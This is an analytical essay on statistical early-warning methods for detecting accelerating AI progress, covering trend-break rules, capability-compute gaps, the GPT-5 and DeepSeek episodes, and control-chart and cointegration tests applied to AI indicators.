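The score rose 7.1 points in the four months from GPT-4o to o1-preview, a rate of about 21 points a year. Whether that raises an alarm depends on the baseline it is compared with.

| Baseline | Points a year | Pace of the step to o1-preview | Alarm? | Three-month gain that triggers an alarm |
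| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 2.6 | 8 times baseline | Yes | 3.2 points |
| All developers' frontier, before April 2024 | 8 | 2.7 times baseline | No | 10 points |
| OpenAI, April to December 2024 | 22 | About equal to baseline | No | 27 points |

The slowest baseline makes the rule too sensitive. It triggers an alarm at about 13 points a year, and the whole frontier has moved faster than that, on average, since April 2024, so the alarm would nearly always be on and would be uninformative. The fastest baseline makes the rule too insensitive, because it requires a gain of 27 points in three months, more than the whole gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It is also partly circular, because the period used to calculate it includes the step to o1-preview.

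None of these baselines is obviously wrong. OpenAI's wording points to 2024, which gives the fastest baseline. Anterola and colleagues would accept either 2024 alone or 2018 to 2024, and either the company's own trend or the industry's. They note that the longer period gives a more precise trend, while 2024 alone gives a somewhat higher one if progress has sped up. In OpenAI's case, the fastest baseline is more than eight times the slowest, a larger gap than the factor of five in the rule itself. Anyone who writes such a rule therefore has to publish the baseline as a number, because an instruction to use the historical trend leaves most of the decision open.

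The rule also relies on very few data points. GPT-4's uncertainty range is 18 points wide, while the slow baseline depends on a gain of only 3 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The errors in the two scores are probably linked because both models took many of the same tests, so the gain is better known than either score, but it is still a weak basis for the rule. With Epoch AI's earlier values, the rate of gain in the step to o1-preview is 9.5 times the slow baseline instead of 8.3.

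Short intervals magnify such errors. If two scores have independent errors of 2 points each, the gain between them is off by about 2.8 points, which over three months amounts to an error of 11 points a year. The three-month minimum at least excludes the worst cases. GPT-4o came out 34 days after GPT-4 Turbo and scored 1.2 points higher, an annual rate of about 13 points. That is nearly eight times OpenAI's pace over the previous year, so this gain would have set off the alarm without the minimum.

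Anterola and colleagues also acknowledge that a fast rise doesn't show that AI caused it, because the company may have bought more computing power or hired more people. They suggest checking whether scores on benchmarks of AI research skill have also accelerated and whether the company's use of computing power has changed. They add that faster progress might justify extra precautions whatever its cause, since it leaves less time to prepare for all other risks.

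The rule also lags, because developers built the latest model without its help, and any boost it gives to research will appear only in its successors. A company could also delay a release to stay below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues present their rule as a minimum that companies may tighten, and it is lenient. They calculate a ratio of 2.66 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, well below the alarm threshold.

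### Whether the scale can show a bend

A trend-break test and a rate rule both assume that one index point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Critics object that the data can't establish this. Benchmark scores show fairly reliably which of two models is better, but the size of the difference depends on the S-shaped curve that the index assumes for every benchmark.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 12, 27 and 50 percent on the same benchmark. On the S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, each model is one unit more capable than the last, so progress is steady. If capability instead rises in a straight line with the score, the gains are 15 and then 23 points, which gives a slope ratio of 1.5. Progress then appears to accelerate only because of the choice of curve.

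Ho and colleagues tried a straight line of this kind, cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and it fitted their data as well as the S-shaped curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. This is reassuring about the general approach, but it also supports the critics, because the fit gives little reason to prefer either one.

More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out in or after April 2024, the month of the supposed break. Many of these newer benchmarks test coding, mathematics or long, multi-step tasks, which suit reasoning models. They may also separate models more finely than the old ones. The slopes in the ECI formula correct for this only if every benchmark follows the assumed curve. If the newer ones don't, the index could bend upwards even while models improve at a steady rate. METR's time horizon combines sets of short and long tasks in a similar way, so its agreement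 with the ECI may partly reflect the same flaw.

Defenders of the index can partly answer this objection by pointing to evidence that its trend doesn't depend much on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues refitted the index on 100 random selections of benchmarks and found a median growth rate of 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full set, with 95 percent of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. Anterola and colleagues rely on this result. But it concerns the overall slope, whereas the alarm depends on the ratio of two slopes. A random selection also usually keeps much the same mix of old and new benchmarks.

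A smooth change of scale can bend a trend only gradually, so a sharp break at one date needs a sudden cause, either in the models or in the tests. The record is too short to show whether the 2024 change was sharp, since several smooth curves predicted it nearly as well as two separate lines did.

Analysts can also check an alarm without trusting the scale. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI value back into the score to expect on each benchmark. After an alarm, an analyst can list the tasks that the best models failed six months earlier and now complete, and judge whether the list looks unusual. The analyst can also recalculate the slope ratio with different curves and with the benchmarks held fixed. Such changes might easily put a ratio of 1.95 on either side of 2. A ratio that stayed above 5 through all of them would be much harder to dismiss as an artefact.

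## The case for watching gaps, and the trend that defines a gap

A capability score can start rising faster because companies bought more chips, found a better way to train models, or tuned their models to the tests. The score looks the same in each case, but an observer who also tracks training compute can check whether extra chips explain the rise. The main argument for watching gaps between indicators is that they help narrow down why a score jumped.

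A capability score should also run ahead of compute at the start of one kind of intelligence explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software and so becomes better at improving it further, without extra hardware. Compute could stay on its old trend while capability rose faster. Forethought finds this especially worrying because a shortage of chips would not slow the loop, and dangerous capabilities could appear before safeguards were ready.

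### Capability as a function of compute

Measuring a gap requires a baseline, here an estimate of how much capability a given amount of compute normally produces. Scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to experimental results, provide one. They show models improving smoothly as training compute grows. Many describe pretraining loss, but similar curves exist for task scores.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a hypothetical example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, reports smaller gains. In its figures, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65 to 75 percent, and a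 trillion-dollar model would reach only about 90 percent. The record pass rates were already higher than that because users had found better ways to apply existing models. A score can therefore rise above a scaling-law baseline without anyone training a new model.

Ho and colleagues use a simple equation for the capability scores behind the ECI:

C = k · log F + b

C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute in FLOP, and log is the natural logarithm. The slope k determines how much capability rises with extra compute. The term b covers everything else that makes one model better than another trained with the same compute, and Ho and colleagues treat it as a measure of algorithmic quality.

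They estimated k from families of models that a developer trained with the same algorithms and data but different amounts of compute. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. At that value, doubling the compute adds about 0.12 to the score, and multiplying it by ten adds 0.39.

With k fixed, b is a model's score minus k · log F. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore match last year's score with a log F that is lower by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77. That takes e^1.77, or about 6, times less compute.

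The other baseline is the growth of training compute, which has been about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At k = 0.168, that adds 0.27 a year to the score, and the usual gain in efficiency adds another 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues measured at the frontier. The two figures match partly because Ho and colleagues calculated b from the same scores, but the total is still a reasonable estimate for an ordinary year. The other years in this table are hypothetical.

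| Year | Growth in compute | Rise in score | Part due to compute | Remainder (rise in b) | Implied efficiency gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 5× | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 6× |
| Spending boom | 25× | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 6× |
| Software surge | 5× | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 30× |
| Software surge, flat compute | none | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 | 30× |

An alarm based on the score alone would go off for both the spending boom and the software surge, although a government could slow the boom by restricting chips and could do little about the surge. It would not go off for the surge with flat compute, because the score rises at its ordinary pace. A gap alarm would go off for both surges but not for the boom.

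The weakness is that b is a remainder. Better algorithms raise it, but so do better training data, tuning to benchmarks, more computation when the model answers, and any error in the compute estimate. A gap therefore rules out some explanations but leaves several possible.

### How fast efficiency normally improves

A rise in b is a warning only if it is faster than usual, and nobody knows the usual rate well. The three LLaMA families gave values of k between 0.12 and 0.20. When k is lower, compute explains less of the progress, so the estimate of efficiency growth is higher. Across the families, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1 to 50 a year. They also looked directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10.

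Other researchers have used different data and definitions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including gains from post-training (the training stages after pretraining). It also lists two estimates of threefold a year, one from 2025 by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and one from 2024 by Ho and co-authors.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead measures how quickly the compute needed to match a level of capability falls once a model has reached it. This catch-up rate can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leading model's output. For each capability level, MIRI drew a line through the most compute-efficient models. The median line showed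 the required compute falling by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave a factor of about 60.

| Estimate | Less compute each year | Stated range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and others, 2024 (pretraining) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Amodei, January 2025 | 4× | a guess, no range |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |
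| MIRI, best guess for catch-up | 20× | 2× to 200× |

Critics soon challenged the MIRI estimate. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one pointed out that the detailed results ranged from just over 1 to over 19,000 times a year, and took this as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic also argued that developers had tuned later models more heavily to the benchmarks. But both sides agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether it would be surprising for a model to match last year's leader with a tenth of the compute.

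A more basic problem is that efficiency may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. With about 10^15 FLOP of training, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM, and with 3 × 10^16 FLOP it was 26 times as efficient. If these trends continue to 10^23 FLOP, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. The switch to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and training data. On this account, much of the seemingly steady progress from new ideas comes from these two older changes, whose benefits grow as developers add compute.

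The experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, so the result for large models is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI also thinks that better data explains much of the gain. At 10 times a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would give a millionfold improvement, which seems too much for the differences in their algorithms to explain. Developers now filter their data heavily and train small models on the output of large ones, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

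If efficiency depends on scale, compute and b aren't separate quantities, and a change in one can look like a change in the other. Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow, because each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time needed to get chips and build data centres. Efficiency growth would then slow too, and an observer might conclude that researchers had run out of ideas when the cause was a shortage of hardware. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page that experiments are now the best way to improve the estimates.

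### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. In Ho and colleagues' data, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. At k = 0.168, that rise of 0.56 is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28. Five months of ordinary efficiency growth, at sixfold a year, would be equivalent to multiplying it by 6^(5/12), or about 2.

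The true gap is probably larger, because GPT-5 seems to have used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) calls this very likely, although OpenAI has not published the numbers. If GPT-5 used half as much, its efficiency gain over GPT-4.5 would be 56-fold rather than 28-fold.

Uncertainty about k matters less here than one might expect, because a lower k raises both the gain inferred from the scores and the gain predicted from the trend.

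| Basis for k | k | Gain implied by the scores | Normal gain in five months | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.1 family | 0.12 | 106× | 3.5× | 30 |
| Average of three families | 0.168 | 28× | 2.1× | 13 |
| LLaMA 2 family | 0.20 | 16× | 1.8× | 9 |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 13× | 1.5× | 8 |

The gap is anywhere from 8 to 30 times the normal gain, but no value of k in the table makes it disappear.

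The choice of models is a more serious weakness, because GPT-5 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 is not. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly 10 times more pretraining compute to match o1 on three mathematics and science benchmarks. Dividing 28 by 10 leaves 2.8, which is not far from the expected 2. This calculation is rough, since reasoning helps less on some other tasks, but it suggests that a single innovation, reasoning, accounts for most of the gap.

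Comparing two reasoning models leads to a similar conclusion. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 2.51 at its high setting. The step from o3 to GPT-5 is equivalent to 2.3 times more compute, compared with about 1.7 times on trend. An observer who had started from o3 would have had little reason to raise an alarm.

GPT-4.5 was also an unusually low starting point. It scored below o1, which was two months older. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* reports that GPT-4.5 used 10 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and performed about as well as that increase would predict, or slightly better. The equation gives a similar result. It predicts a gain of 0.39 over GPT-4 from the extra compute, and the actual gain was 0.49. But nearly two years of ordinary efficiency growth should have added another 0.58, and only 0.10 of that appeared. Part of the leap to GPT-5 was therefore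 OpenAI catching up with the trend.

Comparing two models released close together can give an absurd estimate of efficiency gains. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Ho and colleagues mention this case to warn against reading such comparisons literally. A formal test of whether a gap is larger than chance would produce would need many more models.

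The gap also depends on which compute the observer counts. According to Epoch AI, developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From around September 2024, new reasoning techniques made extra post-training very productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer who spends $2 million on post-training can cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance. OpenAI needed many experiments to make this work, and its total spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Capability diverged from the compute in the final training run, but much less from the compute OpenAI used to develop GPT-5. If a larger model generated some of GPT-5's training data, the figure for the final run also excludes that compute.

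The equation also has no term for inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question. Reasoning models use a lot of it, so part of their improvement requires extra compute for every answer. Someone interested in the total cost of a capability would therefore see a smaller gap. Someone worried about what a model can do regardless of cost might not care, but would still want to know that the extra capability depends on having the chips to run it.

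Even with these corrections, I would not call the gap an artefact. It pointed to a change in method rather than bigger training runs, as Epoch AI's account describes, but it came late. OpenAI's first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and o1-mini on its high setting scores 2.16, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o four months earlier. If the two used similar compute, that is a 10-fold efficiency gain, while the trend predicts less than a 2-fold gain. An observer at the time would have had to guess the compute and would not have had these scores, which Ho and colleagues calculated a year later.

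People could also easily have mistaken the alarm for a sign that an intelligence explosion had started. Epoch AI attributes the change to researchers finding a neglected part of training that was cheap to scale up. Developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every few months only while it was a small share of the total, and Epoch AI expected that to last not much more than a year. If AI were improving itself in a feedback loop, the gap should keep widening after this kind of rapid scaling ended.

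### DeepSeek

The best-known gap alarm in AI came from investors. In late December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that came close to the best American models on some tasks. DeepSeek said training it cost $5.58 million, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Epoch AI estimates that the training took on the order of 10^24 FLOP. *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that pretraining a later DeepSeek reasoning model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, at least 100 times less than for GPT-4.5.

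In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which added reasoning training to V3 and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Public attention surged, and the share price of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell by about 17 percent. Many people concluded that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what American companies needed billions to do. If that had been true, the compute needed to reach that level of capability would have fallen by a factor of hundreds, and demand for chips might have collapsed.

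Part of the gap came from comparing the $5.58 million cost of one training run with the billions that American companies spent on everything. PYMNTS reported that Bank of America called DeepSeek's figure misleading because it left out research, experiments and data, and 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described the true cost of R1 as almost certainly much higher. Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. That would put its total resources within a factor of two or three of those of the major American AI companies.

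Amodei then compared V3's training cost with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. If costs fall about fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have been 3 to 4 times cheaper to train. He judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet by enough to roughly halve the expected cost again, so a cost about 8 times lower than Sonnet's would have been normal. V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper if Sonnet cost $30 million, and 8 times cheaper if Sonnet cost $45 million.

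This reply is open to doubt because Amodei runs a competitor, he was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and both the fourfold rate and the size of V3's disadvantage were his own guesses. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on these guesses. At only twofold a year, the normal reduction would have been about 4 times instead of 8, and V3 would still be within a factor of about two of the trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also gives the fourfold rate some outside support, setting it beside two other estimates of about 3 times a year. Epoch AI, which doesn't compete with DeepSeek, later similarly concluded that rapid software progress makes the company's catch-up much less mysterious, especially if it relied on distillation.

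Amodei's other comparison is perhaps more telling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and outscored it on almost every benchmark, at about a tenth of the price to users. That change was similar in size but caused no market panic.

The DeepSeek alarm was therefore false as a warning of a break in efficiency. Most of the apparent gap came from comparing mismatched costs, and most of the rest was ordinary progress that few people outside the field knew about. Investors who expected companies to buy fewer chips were also going against past experience. Amodei says companies respond to better efficiency by training more capable models, and they spend more overall because those models are worth more.

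One piece of real news in the episode was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected cost reduction, which Amodei considered geopolitically significant. R1 also showed how cheaply a developer could add reasoning to a strong model, at a stage when spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million still brought huge gains. Some readers thought Amodei undersold this. In the discussion of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one asked why he had said so little about R1-Zero, a version trained to reason through reinforcement learning without first being trained on worked examples. The organisers of the ARC-AGI benchmark had called R1-Zero more important than R1. Yet OpenAI had revealed the reasoning gap four months earlier with o1-preview, and the market reacted only when a cheaper model followed.

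GPT-5 led to the opposite mistake that August. Each new generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Its smaller training run seemed to support headlines that scaling was dead. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* criticizes Washington for quickly deciding that the model had failed and that AI would not improve much more. But under the equation, a model that scores higher with less compute is evidence of faster progress in efficiency. A law that relies on training compute to identify dangerous models would also miss this progress.

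## Statistical tests for indicators that stop moving together

The alarms over GPT-5 and DeepSeek came from comparing a few models at a time, so nobody could say how often a gap of that size would arise by chance. Other fields have formal tests for such gaps. Factory engineers use control charts to detect when two measurements on a production line stop agreeing. These charts suit quantities that fluctuate around a steady level. For quantities that keep growing, economists use cointegration tests, which can show when two prices that used to rise together no longer do.

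### Unusual combinations

An ordinary control chart plots one measurement over time and raises an alarm when a reading is too many standard deviations (the typical distance between a reading and the average) from the average. Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos (2006), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts*, warn that monitoring related measurements separately can be very misleading. For example, a height of 190 centimetres is unremarkable, and so is a weight of 50 kilograms, but a person with both is unusual.

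The statistician Harold Hotelling dealt with this in 1947, in work on bombsights. His statistic, T², measures how unusual a whole set of readings is:

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current readings and μ is the list of their past averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each indicator varies and how closely each pair moves together. T² is also known as the squared Mahalanobis distance. For two indicators, it simplifies to:

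T² = (z₁ + z₂)² / (2(1 + ρ)) + (z₁ − z₂)² / (2(1 − ρ))

z₁ and z₂ are the two readings, in standard deviations above or below average, and ρ is their past correlation. The left-hand term measures how far the indicators have moved together, and the right-hand term measures the gap between them. At a correlation of 0.9, the divisors are 3.8 and 0.2, so a gap counts 19 times as much as a shared movement of the same size.

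If the readings follow a normal distribution, T² exceeds 9.2 only 1 percent of the time, which makes 9.2 a natural threshold.

| Readings (standard deviations from average) | Average of the two | T² | Alarm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both 1.5 high | 1.5 | 2.4 | No |
| One 1.5 high, the other 1.5 low | 0 | 45 | Yes |
| One 1.5 high, the other average | 0.75 | 11.8 | Yes |
| One 0.7 high, the other 0.7 low | 0 | 9.8 | Yes |
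| Both 3 high | 3 | 9.5 | Yes |

When one indicator is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and the other is 1.5 below, a composite index that averages them is zero, and separate triggers set at the usual 99 percent limit of 2.6 standard deviations do not fire. T² is almost five times its limit. But as the last row shows, two indicators that rise together have to reach nearly 3 standard deviations before T² raises an alarm, so it is poor at detecting a general acceleration in which every indicator speeds up.

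The result depends heavily on the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same opposite readings of 1.5 would give a T² of 9.0, just below the limit. T² is also the same whether capability runs ahead of compute or falls behind it.

After an alarm, the next step is to find which indicator caused it. The most promising method, according to Bersimis and colleagues, splits T² into one part for each indicator. In the example with a T² of 45, the first indicator's own reading contributes 2.25. The other 42.75 comes from how badly that reading predicts the second indicator's. Starting from the second indicator gives the same two numbers, so the split shows that the relation between them has broken but not which indicator caused the alarm. With more indicators, the parts usually depend on the order of the calculation, and five indicators have 120 possible orders.

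### Slow drifts

T² uses only the latest readings, so it can miss a small gap that persists. Suppose one indicator settles 0.3 standard deviations above its average and the other 0.3 below, with a correlation of 0.9. Without random noise, T² is 1.8 at every reading, well below 9.2.

A multivariate EWMA chart (exponentially weighted moving average) calculates T² on a running average instead:

new average = r × latest reading + (1 − r) × old average

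A small r gives past readings more weight, and with r = 1 the chart becomes an ordinary T² chart. Because averages vary less than single readings, a small persistent gap stands out more. With r = 0.2, the statistic in this example passes 9.2 at the sixth reading. In practice, designers use simulations to choose a limit that gives an acceptable average time between false alarms.

A CUSUM chart (cumulative sum) keeps a running total instead. If the observer already knows which kind of gap to look for, the total is:

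new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + gap − allowance)

The gap is measured in units of its own standard deviation, and the allowance is usually half the shift the observer wants to detect. In the same example, the gap is 1.34 and the allowance is 0.67, so each reading adds 0.67 to the total, which passes a threshold of 4 at the sixth reading. This version suits an observer who worries only about capability getting ahead of compute. Other versions detect gaps in any direction.

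The long memory has a drawback that engineers call inertia. If the running average has drifted one way, a sudden jump the other way has to cancel the drift before it can raise an alarm. Lowry, Woodall and colleagues (1992), in *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, therefore recommend always using such charts alongside one that uses only the latest readings.

All these charts need a calibration period, during which the analyst checks that the process was stable and estimates its averages and correlations. The standard limits assume that successive readings are independent. If high readings tend to follow high readings, the chart can raise false alarms and become less effective. The usual remedy is to fit a model that predicts each reading from earlier ones, then chart the prediction errors.

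### Financial turbulence and systemic stress

Investors have used the same statistic, the Mahalanobis distance, on markets. *Skulls, Financial Turbulence, and Risk Management* (Kritzman and Li, 2010) defines turbulence as unusual behaviour in a set of asset returns, given their history. This includes extreme price moves, correlated assets that stop moving together and uncorrelated assets that start moving together. The title refers to the statistic's origin in a 1927 method for analysing human skulls.

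In *A Survey of Systemic Risk Analytics*, Bisias, Flood and colleagues describe the data as monthly returns from 1973 to 2009 on US stocks, foreign stocks, US bonds, property and commodities. A period counts as turbulent if its score is in the top quarter of the record. The index was high during well-known episodes such as the 1987 crash, Russia's default and the global financial crisis. These matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the rule always labels a quarter of periods turbulent and a long record contains many crises to match them with.

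Kritzman and Li found that investors earned much less for taking risks in turbulent periods, and that turbulence usually lasted for weeks once it began. An investor who missed the onset could therefore still benefit from cutting risk afterwards. Kritzman and Li also used data from turbulent periods to estimate how much a portfolio might lose in a crisis. Their estimates were closer to the worst losses of the financial crisis than the standard ones, which were far too low. But Bisias and colleagues stress that the method gives a better idea only of how bad an extreme event will be, not of when it will happen.

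The European Central Bank's Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress (CISS) treats correlation in the opposite way. *CISS* (Kremer, Lo Duca and Holló, 2012) combines 15 measures of financial stress into five subindices, one for each part of the financial system, and then into a single number. The index rises when the subindices are high and closely correlated, because stress in several markets at once is more dangerous for the economy than stress in one.

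Chavleishvili and Kremer, who later developed a daily version for the euro area and the United States, compare the calculation to working out the risk of an investment portfolio. For two equally weighted markets with stress levels s₁ and s₂, a simplified version would be:

index = ½ √(s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂)

If both markets have a stress level of 0.8, the index is 0.57 when they are uncorrelated and 0.78 when their correlation is 0.9. An ordinary average would be 0.8 in both cases.

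When indicators are highly correlated, T² treats their joint movement as normal, while the CISS treats it as a cause for concern. Neither is a neutral summary of the data, so the choice between them for AI depends on which event the observer expects. An index like the CISS would suit someone who expects hacking, biology and research skills to surge together. T² would suit someone who expects one skill to diverge from the rest, or capability to diverge from compute.

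### Indicators that keep growing

T² assumes that each indicator has a stable average, but training compute and capability scores rise year after year. Comparing such series directly can mislead because almost any two growing quantities are highly correlated. Cumulative rainfall in London since 2015, for example, would closely track the logarithm of training compute, although neither affects the other.

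In 1974, the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed that this problem goes beyond steady growth. They simulated pairs of random walks, series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. The walks in each pair were unrelated, yet ordinary regressions usually produced a statistically significant relationship. Economists call this spurious regression. It happens because the usual test treats each reading as independent evidence, but in a random walk nearly all of each value carries over from the one before.

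The results of such a regression can look like cointegration, which is a real relationship. Two series are cointegrated if each wanders without returning to a fixed level but some weighted difference between them, y − βx, stays close to a stable average. A common illustration is a person walking a dog on a lead. Both may wander anywhere, but the lead limits the distance between them.

Robert Engle and Granger proposed the standard test in 1987:

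1. Check that each series wanders like a random walk, usually with a Dickey-Fuller test.
2. Regress y on x to estimate β.
3. Calculate the residuals, the part of y that the regression leaves unexplained.
4. Test whether the residuals also wander. If they instead keep returning to their average, the series are cointegrated.

The last test needs a stricter threshold than usual, because fitting the regression already sets β to make the residuals small. Once the relation has passed, the residual measures the gap, and an analyst can estimate how quickly past gaps have closed. Søren Johansen's test extends the idea to several series and estimates how many separate stable relations link them. Three indicators, for example, could have none, one or two.

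According to *Oracle Efficient Estimation of Structural Breaks in Cointegrating Regressions* (2020), breaks can hide a cointegrating relation and make these tests uninformative. If capability and compute had one stable relation before 2024 and another afterwards, a test on the whole record might find no relation.

### Checking the relation as data arrive

The Engle-Granger test is applied to a finished record, but a warning system has to check again after every new reading. Repeated checks lead to more false alarms, as they do in Ho and colleagues' trend-break test.

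Trapani and Whitehouse (2020), in *Sequential monitoring for cointegrating regressions*, designed a procedure that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. The analyst estimates β once, from a calibration period in which the relation held, then calculates a residual for each new reading and keeps a running sum of the squared residuals. This sum grows even if the relation still holds, so the procedure compares it with a curve designed to grow faster than the sum in that case and more slowly if the relation breaks. Further steps turn the comparison into a CUSUM statistic with a known threshold.

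The procedure tests for two kinds of break. Either β changes, so that a given amount of x goes with a different amount of y, or the residuals start to wander and the relation disappears. For AI, β might change if extra compute began to produce more capability than before, and the relation might disappear if capability came to depend on something else. An alarm doesn't show which break occurred, and Trapani and Whitehouse suggest following it with a more specialised test.

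In simulations with 1,000 runs for each setting and a target of at most 5 percent false alarms, the procedure raised too many false alarms when it had 25 calibration readings and 75 monitoring readings. With 50 calibration readings and independent successive errors, the false alarm rate was below 5 percent, and moderate dependence between errors made little difference. The procedure also detected most real breaks, and detected them sooner when the calibration period was longer or the break was larger.

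These simulations make the method look somewhat better than it would on real data, because the relation was perfectly stable until the researchers broke it. But they give a rough minimum for how much data a cointegration monitor needs, and 50 readings is far more than most AI indicators have.

### What AI data allow

Excluding the ECI scores from before 2023, which are less reliable, leaves at most 15 quarterly readings up to September 2026. Five of these come before the apparent break in April 2024 and ten after, and a baseline should use readings from only one side of the break.

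Monthly readings would add less information than their number suggests, because the frontier score changes only when a developer releases a better model and much of the series would be repeated values. An analyst could instead treat each model as an observation, since Ho and colleagues had scores for 179 models. The analyst would then test whether a new model scores higher than its compute and release date predict, by more than earlier models' scores have varied. But developers often don't publish the compute behind their leading models, and models from one company aren't independent evidence because they share so many methods and so much data. The analyst would also have to save each edition of the scores, because later revisions change the baseline.

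Steady growth causes a deeper problem. If compute grows fivefold every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and a regression can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. In the ordinary year described earlier, the capability score in Ho and colleagues' data rises by 0.57. Compute accounts for 0.19 of that rise under their lowest estimate of its effect and 0.35 under their highest. Both estimates fit a record of steady growth equally well.

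The two estimates give different predictions as soon as compute leaves its trend, which is when a gap alarm matters most. If compute stopped growing, the low estimate would predict a rise of 0.38 a year from better methods alone, and the high estimate would predict 0.22. An actual rise of 0.38 would be normal under the low estimate but about three-quarters faster than expected under the high one.

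Capability and compute may also have no stable relation. Trapani and Whitehouse allow for a linear time trend in addition to β, which could represent steady gains in algorithmic efficiency. But if new methods arrive irregularly and their benefits last, efficiency behaves roughly like a random walk. Capability and compute would then drift apart without limit even in normal times, so they wouldn't be cointegrated, and the monitoring procedure would have no valid baseline.

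Working with changes instead of levels is safer in that case. An analyst would calculate how much capability and the logarithm of compute rose in each quarter, apply T² to those figures, and add an EWMA or CUSUM chart to catch a modest excess that lasts several quarters. The relation between quarterly changes also has to be stable, but this is a weaker requirement than cointegration.

### How much data a usable test needs

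The T² limit of 9.2 assumes that the analyst knows the true averages and correlations. When the analyst has to estimate them from m past readings of p indicators, the limit rises. Bersimis and colleagues give the formula:

limit = F × p(m + 1)(m − 1) / (m(m − p))

F is the 99th percentile of the F distribution with p and m − p degrees of freedom. The formula gives these limits:

| Past readings (m) | Limit for two indicators | Limit for five indicators |
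| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 21.4 | 109 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 30.3 |
| 50 | 10.6 | 19.2 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 16.9 |
| Averages and correlations known | 9.2 | 15.1 |

With ten past readings, a T² of 45 from two indicators would still raise an alarm, but ten readings give a very uncertain T². If the true correlation is 0.9, the estimate from ten readings will usually fall between 0.62 and 0.98. Even if the analyst knew the averages and standard deviations exactly, the same gap between the indicators could then produce a T² between about 12 and about 190. Whether the alarm went off would therefore depend on chance variation in the calibration readings.

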